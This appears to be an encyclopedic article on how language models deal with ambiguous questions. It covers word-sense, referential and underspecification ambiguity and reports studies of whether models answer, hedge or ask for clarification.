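# Ambiguous questions and language models: do models notice the ambiguity, ask about it, or answer anyway?

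## What makes a question ambiguous?

A question is ambiguous when it has at least two plausible meanings, or readings. Such questions are common in ordinary speech, and people mostly resolve them without noticing. People also put them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The person asking usually has one reading in mind, but the model receives only the words. If it answers a different reading, its answer can still be fluent and look correct.

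A paralegal might ask "Is this case sensitive?" about a delicate legal matter, and a nurse might ask it about a patient. Someone setting a password might ask it to find out whether capital and small letters count as different. Similarly, "Where is the nearest station?" can refer to a railway, police, fire or petrol station. A driver with an empty tank and a tourist with a stolen wallet could both ask it and need directions to different places.

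The station question is ambiguous because of a single word. The question about the case is more complicated, because "case" has several meanings and the words can also group in two ways. For the paralegal, "this case" is the subject and "sensitive" describes it. For the person with the password, "this" alone is the subject and "case sensitive" is a compound adjective, which most people in a hurry write without its hyphen. When words can group in more than one way, linguists call it syntactic ambiguity. *Ambiguity* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "superfluous hair remover", which can mean a remover of superfluous hair or an unnecessary hair remover.

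### Words with several senses

Word-sense ambiguity arises because a word has more than one meaning. Linguists distinguish homonymy, where the meanings are unrelated, from polysemy, where they are different but related. In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio (2021) illustrate homonymy with "match", which can be a stick for lighting fires or a sporting contest, and polysemy with "school", which can be a building, an institution or its staff. "Case" is a homonym because its legal and medical sense comes from a Latin word for an event, while its sense in "upper case" comes from a word for a box, since printers kept their capitals in the upper of two trays. "Station" is polysemous because its senses all descend from a place where people or things stand ready.

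People judge two senses of a polysemous word to be much closer than two meanings of a homonym. Haber and Poesio showed paid online participants the same noun in two short sentences and asked how close its meanings were, on a slider from completely different (0) to completely the same (1). Pairs that used two meanings of a homonym averaged 0.17. Pairs that used two senses of a polysemous word averaged 0.73, not far below the 0.89 for pairs that used one sense twice. A listener who mistakes one meaning of a homonym for the other misses the point of the sentence, while a listener can often understand a remark about a school without choosing between the building and the institution. In a question, however, that choice can change the answer. "How old is the school?" has two correct answers if the institution moved into a new building in 1990, and because the two senses are so close, the person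 answering may not notice the ambiguity.

One way linguists test whether a word has two meanings is conjunction reduction. They take two sentences that use the word in different senses and join them so that the word appears only once. If the word is ambiguous, the joined sentence sounds like a joke or loses a reading. For example, colours can be light and feathers can be light, but "the colours and the feathers are light" sounds odd.

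A detective checking the case may be investigating a murder, while a programmer checking the case may be looking at the capital letters in a file. "The detective and the programmer are checking the case" can mean that both are working on the murder or that both are looking at capitals, but not one of each. This restriction shows that "case" has at least two meanings. "Aunt" has one meaning, which leaves the side of the family open, so we can say "Anna and Ben are visiting an aunt" even if Anna's aunt is her mother's sister and Ben's is his father's.

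The test is less clear-cut than these examples suggest. Haber and Poesio also had participants rate the acceptability of joined sentences. Sentences that used one sense twice averaged 0.83, those that mixed two senses of a polysemous word 0.64, and those that mixed two meanings of a homonym 0.41. The homonym score is low but still some way above outright rejection, and participants agreed much less about acceptability than about closeness of meaning. For a word like "station", the test may not give a clear result. That doesn't matter to the driver with the empty tank, because the directions differ however linguists classify the word.

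### Unclear references, missing details and vague words

A question can have several readings even when the sense of every word is obvious. In referential ambiguity, it is unclear which person, thing or event a name, pronoun or description refers to. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, use the question "Why can it fly?" If the conversation has mentioned a helicopter and a drum, anyone who knows that drums do not fly will take "it" to be the helicopter. If the conversation has also mentioned an owl, "it" could be the helicopter or the owl, and a reader cannot tell which from general knowledge.

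A question is underspecified when it leaves out a detail that the answer depends on. For example, the answer to "What is the legal drinking age?" is 18 in Britain and 21 in the United States, even though the question contains no puzzling word or unclear pronoun.

Philosophers of language generally don't count a missing detail as ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to one of them. The listener doesn't know which sister, but the sentence has a single clear meaning. Researchers who work on language models use the word more loosely, calling a question ambiguous if its plausible readings lead to different answers, whatever the source of the difference. This definition is sensible for a system that has to produce an answer, because an answer to the wrong reading misinforms the user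 equally whatever the source. However, an experiment on "ambiguous questions" may then consist almost entirely of questions that leave out a year or country, which makes it weak evidence about words with several meanings, such as "case".

Vagueness is different from ambiguity. A vague word has borderline cases. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and for others no fact would settle the question. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, places the uncertainty of vagueness in the meaning of the term itself. In "Is the station far?", "station" is ambiguous and "far" is vague. The user can clarify "station" with one word, but would probably have to invent a threshold to explain "far".

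These distinctions are older and tidier than the ones engineers use. Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025), in *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, compared several schemes for sorting ambiguous questions and found that they could classify the same question differently. One scheme classifies a query about the real name of Gwen Stacy, a character in the Spider-Man films, as missing an element, while another classifies it as having a literal meaning that differs from what the user probably meant. Tanjim and colleagues propose three broad groups instead: syntactic, semantic (the wording is unclear) and contextual (the surrounding information is missing). Because schemes differ, percentages for "types of ambiguity" are rarely comparable between studies.

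### Ambiguity in real search questions

Much of the research on language models and ambiguity goes back to AmbigQA, a dataset from 2020. AmbigQA takes its questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries already used to grade question-answering systems. It uses the version in which the questions come without documents. For each of 14,042 questions, annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer, adding the detail that distinguished it. For instance, "Who played Annie?" would become separate questions about the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

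Over half of the questions had several plausible answers. This figure applies to short factual queries written for a search engine, which returns a page of links and lets the user pick. Requests to a chatbot are often longer and may carry more context. The method could also have missed some readings, because it counts a question as unambiguous when the annotators found only one answer. Many of these questions look clear until someone looks them up. For example, a question about Annie could refer to any of three films, but few people who ask it have all three in mind.

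Ambiguous questions often have more than two readings. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA to test whether models recognise ambiguity. Annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous, and these had 2,460 rewrites in total, or about 4.3 each. Su and Cardie sort the ambiguity into six types, with a remainder category.

| Type | What the question leaves open | Example |
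|---|---|---|
| Time | The year, date or season | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several bearers of a name | "Who is Ben Stone?" (several unrelated characters) |
| Version | Which edition, release or remake of one work | "Who played Annie?" |
| Scope | The level of detail, or the part of a larger whole | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" (Europe, the Western Front or a single battle) |
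| Semantic | The meaning of the wording itself | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" (a translation, or the flower that serves as a symbol) |
| Locale | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" (different dates in the US and the UK) |

A question can belong to more than one type. For example, "Who was the president?" specifies neither a country nor a year. Identity is a kind of referential ambiguity, and version mostly is too, while time, scope and locale are kinds of underspecification.

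Only one of the six types covers words with several senses, and it also includes translation problems and syntactic ambiguity. The number of categories doesn't show how many questions fall into each, but human explanations also suggest that word sense is a less common source of ambiguity, since people who said why a question in this data was ambiguous often named missing scope. This is probably because a search query about a film or a war contains enough other words to make the sense of each one clear. "Is this case sensitive?" and "Where is the nearest station?" are therefore not typical of the questions used in most measurements.

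### Why people leave things unsaid

Research on conversation suggests that users' ambiguous questions come from a normal habit of speech rather than carelessness. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts from the idea of common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know they share. Speakers leave out what the common ground already supplies. They and their listeners keep checking that they have understood each other, but only to a standard "sufficient for current purposes". Two friends gossiping, for example, need less precision than a caller taking down a number from directory assistance.

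Asking back is a normal part of conversation. In a recorded exchange that Clark and Brennan discuss, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and then she says no. On their account, he had not managed to ask his question until she understood it, so her check was part of the asking. They also argue that people try to minimise their combined work in a conversation. If a rough phrase plus a quick check takes less work than a perfect phrase, a speaker will use the rough phrase and let the listener help.

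The psychologist Ferreira, in *What Speakers Do and Don't Do to Successfully Communicate*, goes further and describes speakers as largely insensitive to the ambiguity of what they say. He argues that this is because producing language is harder than understanding it. Speakers use the words that come most easily and listeners work out the meaning, a "division of labor" that lets them communicate successfully. In the experiments of *How do speakers avoid ambiguous linguistic expressions?*, people described a bat (the animal) while a baseball bat was also in view. They avoided the ambiguous word only some of the time. Once they had said "bat" for one object, however, they consistently avoided it for the other, so they could notice the ambiguity after they had produced it.

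Newer evidence suggests that speakers are better at avoiding ambiguity. In *Seeing the moose with binoculars*, Ferrell and Rohde had 80 participants listen to a short story with ambiguous sentences, look at a cartoon that showed the intended meaning, and retell the story to someone who had not seen the cartoon. The speakers removed the ambiguity 73.9 per cent of the time, most reliably when it lay in a pronoun. For words with several senses, their performance did not differ significantly from chance. They had just heard the ambiguous sentence and then seen a picture that resolved it, which probably made the ambiguity easier to notice than it is for someone typing a question about their own situation. The two sets of findings are fairly consistent if speakers can spot ambiguity when something draws attention to it, and are worst at spotting it in word choice.

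Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that a language ought to be ambiguous. They reason that context usually provides part of the meaning, so an efficient language will drop words that repeat it, leaving sentences that have several meanings out of context. Ambiguity also lets speakers reuse short, easy words for different meanings.

All of this depends on the listener having the context. If someone holding an empty petrol can asks "Where is the nearest station?", a passer-by does not need to ask which kind. A language model may get only the five words. Earlier messages can supply some common ground, as the helicopter and the drum do in Ellinger and Groh's example, but a user who talks to a chatbot as they would to a person may leave out things that only someone present could see.

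### Four kinds of reply

A model can give the station question a direct answer, which commits to one reading without mentioning others, such as directions to the railway station alone. It can give a hedged answer, which states the reading it assumes or covers several, such as directions to the railway station and a line on where to find the police. It can also ask a clarifying question about which kind of station the user wants, or abstain, which means declining to answer.

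The number of readings limits how a model can respond. A reply can cover four kinds of station in a few lines, but "Who was the president?" has too many possible answers to list.

Tanjim and colleagues also describe systems that rewrite the user's question before answering it. Such a system might use earlier messages to turn "How many do I have?" into "How many segments do I have?" The user gets what looks like a direct answer and does not learn that the system filled a gap. Tanjim and colleagues rate the risk of a mistake as high for this silent rewriting, low for a long answer that covers several readings, and nil for a clarifying question, though the last rating does not account for the time and patience the user needs to answer one.

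Studies classify these replies differently, which affects the percentages they report. Su and Cardie had a language model label each reply according to whether it refused, asked a clarifying question or answered. A reply could get several labels, so an answer followed by "or did you mean the 1999 film?" counts as both answering and asking. They had no label for hedged answers, so a reply that covers three readings and asks nothing counts as "only answered", just like a reply that picks one reading without saying so. Ellinger and Groh do label hedging, but only when the wording is conditional or speculative, such as "if you meant". They count a reply that explains how both the helicopter and the owl fly, without such wording, as an attempt at an answer. The rate of "answers" in such studies is therefore an upper limit on the rate of direct answers in the sense used here.

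The wording of a reply is one sign of how confident a model is. Researchers can also measure confidence directly, for instance as the probability the model assigns to its answer, and then check calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80 per cent confidence, about eighty of them are correct.

An answer to an ambiguous question can be correct for one reading but not the one the user intended. A model can be nearly certain where the railway station is and have very little reason to think that the user is asking about the railway station. A single confidence figure may reflect either kind of certainty or a mixture of the two. One of Su and Cardie's measures accepts an answer if it matches the answer to any of the readings, so a model that names the actress from the 1982 *Annie* scores a point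 even if the user had just watched the 2014 film. A model could be well calibrated by that measure and still often answer a reading the user did not intend.

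## How does a model settle on one sense of a word?

Rather than picking a sense from a dictionary, a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises those numbers based on the other words it has received. When the revision goes well, "station" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about trains than in one about arrests. The model follows the same procedure when the other words give no clue to the sense, and it still produces an answer.

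### One word, several vectors

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) uses the sentences "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". In both, "lamb" starts with the same vector, which blends the meat and the animal.

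The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which add information from other tokens to each token's vector. A head computes three new vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of "lamb" with the keys of "lamb" and the words before it, and converts the matches into weights that add up to one. It then computes the weighted sum of those words' values. If "marinated" has most of the weight, the information added to "lamb" is mostly about marinating. The layer merges the results of all its heads and passes the revised vector on. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024) identifies this mechanism, self-attention, as the point where a word's representation becomes sensitive to context.

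After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a prediction of the next token. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, write this step as

p(next token = j | text so far) = softmax(We)ⱼ

Here e is the final vector and W is a large matrix that turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The system picks a token, often the most likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model never has to record which sense of "lamb" it has adopted. The sense shows only in what becomes likely afterwards, such as words about cooking.

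Word order matters too, because in the models behind most chatbots, a token can draw information only from earlier tokens. Rivière and Trott therefore used only sentences in which the clue comes before the ambiguous word. If a user types "Where is the nearest station? My tank is empty", the vector for "station" contains nothing about the tank. The model can still combine information about the station and the tank at later tokens, so its answer may be about petrol.

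Rivière and Trott tested how well this works in Pythia, a family of open models from 2023. They took 504 pairs of sentences that share a noun and compared the distance between the noun's two vectors with people's ratings of how related its meanings were. In the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), distance explained 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, it explained about 60 per cent, close to the human benchmark of 64 per cent.

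Rivière and Trott also looked for the attention heads that help the model separate senses. In the smallest model, one head gave the clue word 76 per cent of its weight on average, but largely because the clue came immediately before the ambiguous word. When they inserted two words between them, as in "friendly sort of lamb", most of the weight went to "of". A neighbouring head kept its weight on "friendly". Disabling these two heads damaged the model's separation of senses more than disabling two others in the same layer. In a model with 410 million parameters, disabling the six most promising heads had an effect about thirty times smaller, and no detectable effect in the last layer. Larger models seem to have many heads that do overlapping work, so probably no single head determines the sense of a word.

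### Where in the network the senses separate

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through every layer of GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). Each test item used one word in two sentences, with a different sense in each, such as a grizzly bear and a grief that someone couldn't bear. Between 156 and 167 pairs of homonyms per model passed their checks, along with about 90 pairs of words whose senses have diverged, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device.

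At each layer, researchers measured the distance between the word's two vectors, one for each sense, and how much the next-token predictions would differ if the model stopped there. The vectors moved apart up to the middle layers and then moved part of the way back together, but the predictions kept diverging and differed most in the last layers. A small difference between late vectors can therefore lead to very different predictions, so comparing only those vectors would underestimate how well the model separates the senses. This matters for search engines and other systems that treat nearby vectors as having similar meanings.

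A difference between vectors might still have no effect on the output. Scott and colleagues tested for an effect with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state during a run and records what changes. For the lamb sentences, the experimenter runs the model on "marinated lamb", copies the vector for "lamb" at some layer, and pastes it over the vector for "lamb" in a run on "friendly lamb". If that vector carries the word's sense, the predictions should switch to those for the meat. The overlap in the table is the share of the ten most likely next tokens that match those for the sentence the vector came from.

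| Model | Distance between the two vectors (early, middle, late layers) | Overlap after the swap (early, middle, late layers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 77–79%, 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28–34%, 73–78%, 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23–24%, 66–69%, 95% |

The late figures are the most striking but the least informative, because the model computes its prediction from the word's final vector, and replacing that vector just before the end more or less has to replace the prediction. After an early swap, the remaining layers can still draw on the original sentence and mostly restore the word's original sense. By the middle layers, the word's own vector carries most of what determines the prediction.

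Other features of the experiment also make it unclear how much of this concerns meaning. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose predictions already differed by a set amount, so they could not have found words whose senses a model fails to separate. Some of the differences are also grammatical, since nouns and verbs tend to be followed by different words, whatever their meanings. In one of the example sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", the word "river" comes too late to affect the vector for "bank". They did check that moving a word to another position, as in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", changes its vector much less than a change of sense does. That rules out position as the explanation, but not every other difference between the sentences.

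The pattern was the same for homonyms and for words like "mouse", whose senses are related. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) had earlier traced homonyms layer by layer in English and Chinese and found that the layer that separated senses best depended on the model family.

### Choosing a sense from a list

Internal differences are useful only if a model can act on them. The standard test is word-sense disambiguation, in which a system receives a sentence, a target word and a list of possible senses, and must choose the sense that fits. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, gave six open models 33,566 sentences built around 20 words with clearly distinct senses, such as "crane", "seal" and "spring". The best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, chose correctly 97.0 per cent of the time when it explained its choice first and 96.6 per cent when it did not. The weakest,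 Mistral 7B, scored 89.2 per cent with an explanation and 68.8 per cent without. Each word had between two and five senses, so guessing would have scored at most 50 per cent on any word.

Finer distinctions between senses are harder for models. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025), GPT-4o performed nearly as well as systems built specifically to identify word senses. According to a summary of the field in *Inspicio* (2026), it still trailed expert human annotators, and even the strongest systems make mistakes on rare or subtle senses.

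Zhou and colleagues then tested the models without a list of senses. They gave the models two sentences containing the same word and asked whether it had the same meaning in both. Average accuracy was 74.9 per cent, or 78.5 per cent when the models explained themselves first. Adding the list raised these figures to 81.0 and 84.9 per cent. The list may help because it defines the word, but it also shows how finely to divide the word's meanings, which the question alone doesn't specify. For example, a dictionary editor could defend putting a chess club and a committee of officials under the same sense of "club" or under different ones.

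Without a list or an explanation, the models usually distinguished meanings too finely. Half of the pairs had the same meaning, but the models answered "different" 69 per cent of the time. They recognised 94 per cent of the pairs that differed and only 56 per cent of those that matched. Human annotators reviewed 120 of the errors and found 32 in which the model's distinction was too fine and none in which it was too coarse. In another 39, they agreed with the model rather than the official answer. On a second set of pairs, with subtler senses taken from the dictionary-like database WordNet, they agreed with the model in 76 of 140 supposed errors. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore mistakes in the answer key. All six models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

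A model that distinguishes two meanings of "club" when asked to compare them has information about both. If it later answers a question about a club without mentioning the second meaning, a lack of information about the word is unlikely to be the cause.

Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, set a harder task. They asked GPT-4o and two Llama models to sort all the occurrences of a word in a body of text into senses, without listing the senses or saying how many to expect. All three did worse than a rule that puts every occurrence into one group, partly because the Llama models lost track of the task after about 300 examples. Sometimes a model refused or asked for a list of senses. The rule is also hard to beat because many words in ordinary text have only one sense and many others appear mostly in one.

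The sentences in all of these tests normally make the sense of the word clear. Scott and colleagues designed theirs to do so, and Zhou and colleagues used sentences that already had a correct answer. They define the task as choosing the sense s with the highest probability P(s | w, c), given the word w and its context c. This rule returns a sense however weak the evidence is. If four senses had probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, it would choose the one at 0.26, just as it would choose one at 0.99. The models had no option to reply that more than one sense was possible. A model could score 97 per cent on such a test and still give no sign when the context leaves the sense unclear.

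### When the context settles nothing

The modal verbs "may" and "must" show how a model chooses a sense when it has little context. "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is obliged to be there, or that the speaker has concluded that Alex is there, perhaps after finding Alex's bedroom empty. In American English text, "must" expresses obligation or something similar about 84 per cent of the time, while "may" expresses possibility rather than permission about 83 per cent of the time. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested whether models favour the same senses. They averaged the vectors of labelled examples of each sense, then checked which average was nearer to the vector of a new "may" or "must".

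When sentences were presented alone, GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B strongly favoured the frequent sense. They got 98 to 99 per cent of its examples right, but only 8 to 27 per cent of the examples of the rare sense. This preference did not come from the mix of sentences in the test, which had 637 examples of "must" as a conclusion and only 417 of "must" as an obligation. When a preceding sentence made the sense clear, both models got at least 90 per cent right for every sense of both verbs.

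GPT-2 and Pythia cannot use the words that follow "must" when they form its vector, so they had very little context to use. RoBERTa, an older type of model that uses the words on both sides, scored between 87 and 99 per cent on the same isolated sentences. The results for GPT-2 and Pythia therefore reflect the sense they initially assign to a word more than their final interpretation of a sentence. One exception was that GPT-2 did badly on the frequent sense of "may" in a sample of mothers' speech to young children, although that sample had only 16 examples of each sense. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and Başar and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way.

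An experiment with newer models suggests that frequency still matters but is easy to override. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, Mandarin sentences to translate into English, along with a false definition of one familiar word, such as "apple" for the word that means "programmer". The models used the false meaning in 75 per cent of translations, and did so slightly more often for the least frequent words (79 per cent) than for the most frequent (71 per cent). The rest of the sentence had a larger effect. The models used the false meaning 86 per cent of the time when the sentence suited it, as a remark about ripeness suits an apple, and 64 per cent of the time when the sentence suited the usual meaning.

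Wu and colleagues even told the models to ignore any new definitions, and most of the translations still used them. The rate ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98 per cent for Gemma-3-27B. Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered the overall rate from 75 to 57 per cent. So a user who adds a line about the intended sense will usually get that sense. The person asking for the nearest station has added no such line, often because they haven't realised they need to.

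### Definitions in simple language

A request to define a word with several meanings gives the model no context for choosing one. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 (DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B) to define 164 such English nouns. They counted a reply as complete if it gave every main meaning in WordNet, mentioned that the word had other meanings, or asked which context the user had in mind. A looser measure accepted any reply that gave more than one meaning. The table shows the range across the five models, with "bat" as the example.

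| Request | More than one meaning given or acknowledged | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the definition of 'bat'?" | 93–97% | 69–84% |
| "What is the definition of 'bat' in simple language?" | 61–83% | 22–44% |
| "Explain 'bat' like I am 5 years old." | 9–36% | 1–16% |

When asked for an ordinary definition of a word that can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, GPT-4o mini described both, but it described only the animal when asked to use simple language. When models left meanings out, they tended to keep the most prominent ones. Definitions in simple language also covered fewer meanings overall in Arabic, French, Russian and Chinese, with a couple of exceptions in Chinese. Ellinger and Groh later found that simple language had a similar effect on how models handle unclear pronouns.

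Ellinger and colleagues do not require a reply to list every meaning of a word, and a short remark that the word has other meanings would have been enough. A five-year-old who asks about a bat probably wants to hear about one kind of bat, but the remark would add very little for the child to read. Simple language is also for adults who are learning English or have cognitive impairments, and they may be less able to tell that the reply has answered the wrong question.

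The models could produce meanings they had omitted. When Ellinger and colleagues added the sentence "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning", the share of complete replies to the five-year-old request rose to between 30 and 59 per cent, but GPT-4o mini's score on ordinary definitions fell by 17 points. Further training on only 116 pairs of better and worse replies raised Llama 3.1 8B from 50 to 76 per cent on simple definitions of words outside the training set. Nobody checked whether either method makes a model invent extra meanings for words that have only one.

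The high scores for ordinary definitions don't carry over to questions like a request for directions to the nearest station. The person asking wants an address, and the question doesn't draw attention to the word "station" as a request for its definition would.

### The station question in numbers

An invented example shows what a habit of choosing the likeliest sense costs. Suppose that a model receives "Where is the nearest station?" with no other information, and that it gives the possible readings these probabilities:

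| Reading | Probability |
|---|---|
| Railway station | 0.60 |
| Police station | 0.15 |
| Radio station | 0.15 |
| Petrol station | 0.10 |

A real model need not contain such a table. The numbers stand for how likely its reply is to adopt each reading. Suppose also that they match what people mean, so that 60 of every 100 people who type the question want a train. If the model always chooses the most likely reading, it gives those 60 people what they wanted and fails the other 40. Everyone with an empty tank or a stolen wallet is among the 40, because the model gives them directions to a train station too.

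Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities would be worse. The chance that the model's reading matches the user's would be 0.6² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.1² = 0.415, so it would misread 58.5 per cent of people. If the model has to commit to one reading, the likeliest is the best choice, but the 40 people who meant something else get no warning.

The user gets no warning that the model has chosen between readings, because the model computes each token from everything before it, including the words it has just written. Suppose the user asks for the nearest station and the reply starts "The nearest railway station is". The uncertainty about the reading affects only the word "railway", which had a probability of 0.6. Once that word is in place, the rest of the sentence is about a railway station, and every later word may have a probability near 0.99 if the model has the right map. Someone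 who had typed "Where is the nearest railway station?" would receive the same sentence. Entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is, would be higher at "railway", but the user sees only the word.

A little context can change the result. Suppose people looking for petrol are 20 times as likely as the others to mention an empty tank. If the user mentions one, the weight of the petrol reading rises from 0.1 to 2, while the other three together stay at 0.9. The petrol reading's probability becomes 2 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.69, which makes the correct reading the most likely.

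The example assumes that the model's probabilities match what people mean. Zucchet and colleagues give one reason why they might not. They use "ambiguity" more broadly, to mean any point in a text where several next tokens are plausible, and they argue that models learn such points less accurately. In their analysis of the final prediction step, a point with four equally likely continuations takes up about four times as much of the model's capacity as a point with only one, and it takes longer to learn. A model might therefore correctly rank the railway as the most likely reading but be wrong to give it a probability of 0.6.

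A model also learns from text how common each sense is, and people don't write about the different kinds of station in the same proportions as they look for them. Police stations are common in crime novels and news reports, while hardly anyone writes about filling up with petrol. If only 45 of the 100 people wanted a train, the model would still send all of them to the railway station, which would be the wrong place for 55 of them.

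## What do models do with an unclear "it" or a shared name?

A pronoun such as "it" has almost no meaning of its own, so a model has to work out from the conversation what the pronoun refers to. Many names belong to more than one person or thing. To interpret either, the model needs facts about the world that a dictionary doesn't supply, such as which things can fly or which Senator Grundy sat in the Senate in 1830.

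### A helicopter, an owl and a drum

Ellinger and Groh tested how models interpret pronouns in short conversations. The user asks for one sentence about each of several things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum. After the model answers, the user asks "Why can it fly?" They used eight such questions, including "Why is it sweet?" and "Why can it climb trees?"

Ellinger and Groh built two datasets, ClearRef and SharedRef. Each of the 52 conversations in ClearRef mentions one thing that fits the question and one that doesn't, so common sense is enough to tell which is meant. Each of the 227 conversations in SharedRef mentions two things that fit and one that doesn't, like the helicopter, the owl and the drum. They tested DeepSeek v3, GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on both datasets in five languages. They ran every question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for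 simple language.

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified the replies and agreed with a human annotator on 98 per cent of a sample of 500. A clarifying question always counted as correct. A hedged reply, such as one that starts "If you're referring to a raven", counted as correct if it named at least one of the things. A plain answer had to name everything that fitted, but could also mention the drum. A stricter count, labelled "exact" in the table below, included only replies that named everything that fitted and nothing else.

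On ClearRef, every model scored above 90 per cent in every language, with or without a request for simple language. On a stricter count, without that request, the average share of exact replies across the five languages ranged from 59 per cent for DeepSeek v3 to 80 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, so models often mentioned the drum. Qwen3-32B also hedged or asked for clarification in many cases where only one referent made sense.

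SharedRef separated the models much more clearly. These are the English results:

| Model | Correct | Correct, simple language | Exact | Exact, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 18% | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 33% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 61% | 48% | 4% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14% | 5% | 7% | 4% |

GPT-4o mini averaged below 13 per cent across the five languages. Even the better models rarely asked clarifying questions. Averaged over the languages, GPT-4o asked one in about 5 per cent of its replies and Qwen3-32B in about 8 per cent.

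Asking for simple language raised the share of answers with no hedge or question from 78 to 97 per cent across all models and languages. Such an answer can still cover both the helicopter and the owl, but GPT-4o's fall from 81 to 18 per cent shows that most of its simple answers left one out.

### Does a correct reply show that the model noticed?

A reply that explains the helicopter's rotors and then the owl's wings counts as correct, even if it never mentions that "it" was unclear. Such a reply gives the user the explanation they wanted, but it is weak evidence that the model recognised two readings, since a model that comments on everything in the conversation would produce much the same reply. DeepSeek v3 may have done this in English, where 61 per cent of its replies were correct but only 4 per cent were exact.

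GPT-4o's score of 81 per cent is better evidence. Only 30 per cent of its English replies were plain answers, so at least 51 of those percentage points came from replies that hedged or asked a question. The scoring hardly matters for the weakest models, because they failed even though they could have passed by naming both things.

The order of the things also affected which ones models named. When Ellinger and Groh tried every order in English, Llama 3.1 8B named the thing in third place 47 per cent of the time and the one in second place 17 per cent of the time. Without a bias, each place would get about 33 per cent. The scores in the table come from one fixed order, and the average scores across all orders were lower.

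Reasoning aloud did not reliably help. Ellinger and Groh told GPT-4o to try to resolve the ambiguity with common sense first, and to ask if the question was still ambiguous. Its score fell from 81 to 44 per cent. About half the time it chose one of two things that fitted, although it recognised that each fitted when asked about them separately. The instruction to resolve the ambiguity may have encouraged it to pick one. With simple language, the same instruction improved its score.

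Further training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score sharply, so its low result is not a fixed limit of a small model. The experiment did not include a comparison with people, who might also answer "Why can it fly?" by explaining why the owl can fly, without asking what "it" means.

### People who build first and ask later

People often act on a guess when an instruction is ambiguous, at least when they are building with toy blocks. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 typed dialogues from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, in which pairs of people build structures from coloured blocks in a virtual world. The architect can see the target structure but can't touch the blocks, and the builder places them as instructed. Madge and colleagues combined two existing sets of annotations, one in which experts had marked phrases with two or more possible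 referents and one from a separate project that had marked clarifying questions. They then gave models each dialogue up to a chosen point and compared the models' replies with what the human builder did next.

Sixteen phrases could refer to more than one thing in the block world, such as "the red end" of a row that was red at both ends. The human builders asked about none of them. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question for five of the phrases, DeepSeek-R1 8B for three and Llama 3.2 3B for two. Llama 2 13B did so for none, or for three when the prompt included a worked example of reasoning. In another 24 cases the unclear word referred to part of the conversation, and often a builder could carry on without knowing exactly what it meant, as with "that" in "that's perfect".

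The builders did ask questions (the annotators counted 182), but mostly about details of the task such as colour or direction ("diagonally or nah?"). They would also place some blocks and then type "like that?", which none of the models did. This resembles the rough phrase and quick check that Clark and Brennan describe. Building before checking sometimes wasted effort. When one architect mentioned "the previous one", the builder acted on the wrong block and had to redo the work, whereas a model given the same dialogue asked which block the architect meant.

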